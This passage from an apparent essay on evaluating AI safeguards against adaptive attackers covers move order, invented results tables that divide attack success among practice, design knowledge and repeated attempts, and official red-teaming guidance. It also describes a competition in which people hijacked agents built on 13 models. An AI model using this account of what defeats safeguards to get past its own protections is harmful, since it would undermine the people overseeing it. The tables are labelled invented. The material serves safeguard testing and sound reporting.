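| How quickly disguise reduces an attack's value | Normal data accepted when the defender leads | Normal data accepted when the defender follows |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 29% | 95% |
| Moderately | 46% | 85% |
| Steeply | 83% | 94% |

A defender that moves first has to allow for a stronger disguise, so it draws a tighter boundary and rejects more normal data. When disguise is easy, the change of order alone raises the share of normal data rejected from 5% to 71%. A report that gave only the attack success rate would not show this increase. GovAI recommends publishing how often safeguards block harmless requests, which would reveal it.

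Tests on language models usually change several conditions together. CAISI came close to separating two of them, tailoring attacks to the model and repeating them. In one experiment, red-teamers wrote attacks for the model under test and tried them on tasks they hadn't used during development. These attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. In another, repeating the attacks 25 times on each of the five tasks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The two increases come from different sets of tasks, so they can't be added together. The first reflects the red-teamers' skill and preparation time as well as the advantage of moving last.

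An evaluator could separate the effects of order, knowledge and effort by comparing four teams with similar skills. One team practices on an undefended model, and another spends the same number of hours and queries on the defended one, which changes the order but not the preparation time. A third team also gets the design documents, and a fourth gets 200 scored attempts per task instead of one. The operator might, for example, tolerate success on 20% of tasks, however many attempts the attacker makes.

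| Invented results | Attack success rate | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers haven't seen the defense | 2% | +18 points |
| They practice on the defended system | 15% | +5 points |
| They also read its design | 30% | −10 points |
| They also get 200 attempts per task | 85% | −65 points |

The defense passes until the attackers read its design. Of the 83 points between the first and last rows, order added 13, knowledge 15 and effort 55, but these shares depend on the sequence in which the evaluator added the conditions. We need the results for the other combinations to see this.

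| Attack success rate (invented) | Haven't seen the defense | Practiced on it | Practiced on it and read its design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 2% | 15% | 30% |
| 200 attempts | 6% | 65% | 85% |

If the evaluator adds the extra attempts first, they account for only 4 points, because 200 attacks aimed at a different system don't help much. Practicing on the defended system then adds 59 points and reading the design adds 20, for the same total of 83. The extra attempts and the chance to practice each make the other more useful, so no single number describes the effect of either. Adding the attempts first makes effort seem almost irrelevant and the order of moves seem to matter most.

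One solution is to average over the possible sequences. There are three in this example, since the attackers practice before they read the design and the extra attempts can come at any point. The averages are 28.3 points for order, 18.3 for knowledge and 36.3 for effort. Game theorists call this kind of average, when taken over all sequences, a Shapley value. It divides the total fairly, but the company can't tell from it what to change.

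For that, the company should start from the attacker it expects and remove one advantage at a time. Against the attacker who succeeds 85% of the time, hiding the design would lower the rate to 65%, and allowing only one attempt would lower it to 30%. Neither is enough alone, but doing both would lower the rate to 15%, which leaves a margin of 5 points.

A margin of 5 points also requires a fairly large test. With 15 successes on 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 23%, so the true rate could be above the tolerated 20%. With 60 successes on 400 tasks, it runs from about 12% to 19%.

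### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance increasingly assumes that attackers will respond to a defense. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Majumdar and Chavan cite a proof of this kind, by Apostol Vassilev, that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every possible attack. Such a proof is a reason to let the attacker move last in a test, but it doesn't show how hard the remaining attacks are to find.

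The U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) gave the most specific instructions. Its January 2025 draft recommends giving the red team at least as much information as a real attacker would have and stating anything the team doesn't know about the safeguards. Developers should also compare the team's expertise, resources and time with the attacker's. If the team has less, developers can compensate by giving it more access or an easier task. They should consider every level of access an attacker might have, from ordinary queries to the model's parameters, and find the lowest level at which the team succeeds.

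The draft asks developers to record the red team's goal, expertise, resources, access and time, which cover most of an evaluator's assumptions about knowledge and effort. But the documentation it lists for these tests omits the number of attempts and the tolerated rate, and nobody can calculate a margin without them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a five-step process in which the developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists those safeguards, collects evidence, plans regular reassessments and explains why all this is sufficient. The institute considers it valuable to name the attackers and any assumptions in the first step. The evidence can come from red teams, automated attacks or existing datasets, so it can include both static and adaptive tests, and readers need the stated assumptions to know what each result covers.

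CAISI is more explicit that security tests need to adapt. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. An evaluator who can run only a static test might therefore do best to collect its attacks from the most robust models available. The replay experiments in *Adaptive Adversaries* showed a less regular pattern, so even those attacks may miss weaknesses specific to another model.

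Shared terms would make reports easier to compare. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy that classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The draft is open for comment until December 18. However, GovAI finds still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective.

Developers' 2026 reports differ in how much they disclose. Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 describes the automated attacker and its number of attempts, while OpenAI gave only one prompt-injection score for GPT-5.5, according to VentureBeat's comparison. Without the test conditions, a single score could correspond to any row of the invented table, with margins from +18 to −65 points.

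### A model reporting statement

A few lines are enough to state the assumptions behind a margin. They should include the model version and date, because companies often update hosted models without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues point out. They should also list what the testers couldn't access, since outside evaluators often get less access than they need. The following statement uses the invented results above and adds a few more invented details.

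> From November 2 to 13, 2026, testers attacked version 3.2 of the assistant with its input filter on. The developer kept the system fixed, and the testers chose their attacks after practicing on it. They could read the design documents and see every reply, but they didn't have the model's parameters. They prepared for 120 hours and had 200 attempts at each of 400 tasks. They succeeded on 85% of the tasks (95% confidence interval: 81% to 88%). The operator tolerates a 20% success rate, so the safety margin is −65 percentage points. For testers with one attempt and no design documents, the success rate was 15% and the margin was +5 points. The filter blocked 0.5% of harmless requests. These results don't cover later versions or attackers who can train the model. The developer will repeat the test after any change to the model or the filter.
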